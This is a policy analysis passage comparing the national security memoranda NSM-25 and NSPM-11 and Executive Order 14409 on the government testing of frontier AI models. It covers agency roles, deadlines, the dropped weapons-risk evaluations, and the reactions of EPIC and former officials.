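Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI capabilities". This is wrong if it refers to the administration as a whole, since CAISI had signed three agreements for such evaluations a month earlier. The order newly gave the NSA and other security agencies their own way to access unreleased models.

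### How NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum

Three days later, on day 589 of NSM-25, Trump signed NSPM-11. Its Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". "Associated guidance" most naturally refers to the rules on the government's own use of AI that Biden's White House issued alongside NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase covers NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance for developers, which also cites a separate law as its basis.

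The new memorandum, NSPM-11, has its own provisions for testing whether soldiers and intelligence officers can rely on the AI systems they use. Section 3.3 of NSM-25 was mainly about whether criminals, terrorists or foreign states could use a commercial model to do great harm. The table compares both with the order on early access.

| | NSM-25, section 3.3 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | NSPM-11 |
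|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | Find out whether people could misuse commercial models | Find out which models are unusually good at hacking | Make sure the government's AI systems are reliable and secure |
| Main dangers | Cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and autonomy | Cyber | Malfunction, attack and outside interference |
| Agencies in charge | US AISI, NSA, Energy Department and others | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Mainly defence and intelligence agencies |
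| Commerce Department | Leads unclassified tests | NIST gives advice | Not among the addressees |
| Access before public release | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a limit of 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No scheme |
| Deadlines | 120 to 540 days | 60 days | 90 and 120 days |

NSPM-11 ordered White House officials and others to write a plan by 3 September 2026 for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include a "test range" for trying out AI systems meant for national security work, if Congress provides the money. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing such systems by 3 October. They would publish the methods only "where appropriate".

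Another provision comes closer to the old tasks. The Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI technology. These could include joint red-team exercises. But the aim is to stop adversaries from stealing or copying American models, not to find out what a terrorist could do with them.

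The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Energy Department's duties to evaluate models for nuclear risk and report to the President ended with NSM-25, as did the plans for classified chemical and biological tests. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex, which might contain replacements for these tasks. The Energy Department could also continue testing models without an instruction, as its 2027 budget request already included evaluations of frontier models.

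NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. These companies may still take part in tests, because the memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements".

The White House kept changing the arrangements for dealing with AI companies. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies and others, Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its role overlaps with that of CAISSI, which NIST was still describing as the industry's main contact seven weeks later.

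Days before that announcement, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether the companies' systems work as intended. This could lead to more testing, but by auditors instead of government agencies.

### The argument over the replacement

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls NSM-25 outdated. It says the memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

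Neither complaint is really about the tasks in section 3.3. The first probably refers to rules on matters such as discrimination in the government's own use of AI. The second reflects a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Anthropic was also the only company known to have worked with NNSA on nuclear tests, but testing a company's model does not make the armed forces depend on it.

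*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, defends the rules that the White House considers a burden. The framework issued with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 promises to respect civil liberties without telling agencies how to do so. It also criticises a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover many non-citizens too. EPIC does not discuss the loss of the tests for weapons risks.

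Two former officials played down the change. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see a dramatic break either. He approved of the emphasis on testing, warning that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

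Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw a bigger shift. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, where he and Horowitz give separate assessments, Nguyen writes that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through NIST on a voluntary basis, while Trump was bringing it in-house and making it a condition of government contracts. He supports the new approach but wants Congress to write its main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

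Nguyen draws too sharp a contrast, because NSM-25 had already assigned classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department, and CAISI continued voluntary testing after Trump replaced the memorandum. Horowitz is right about continuity in how the armed forces should use AI, which was his subject. There is much less continuity with section 3.3 of NSM-25, because no published part of NSPM-11 requires an agency to find out whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon.
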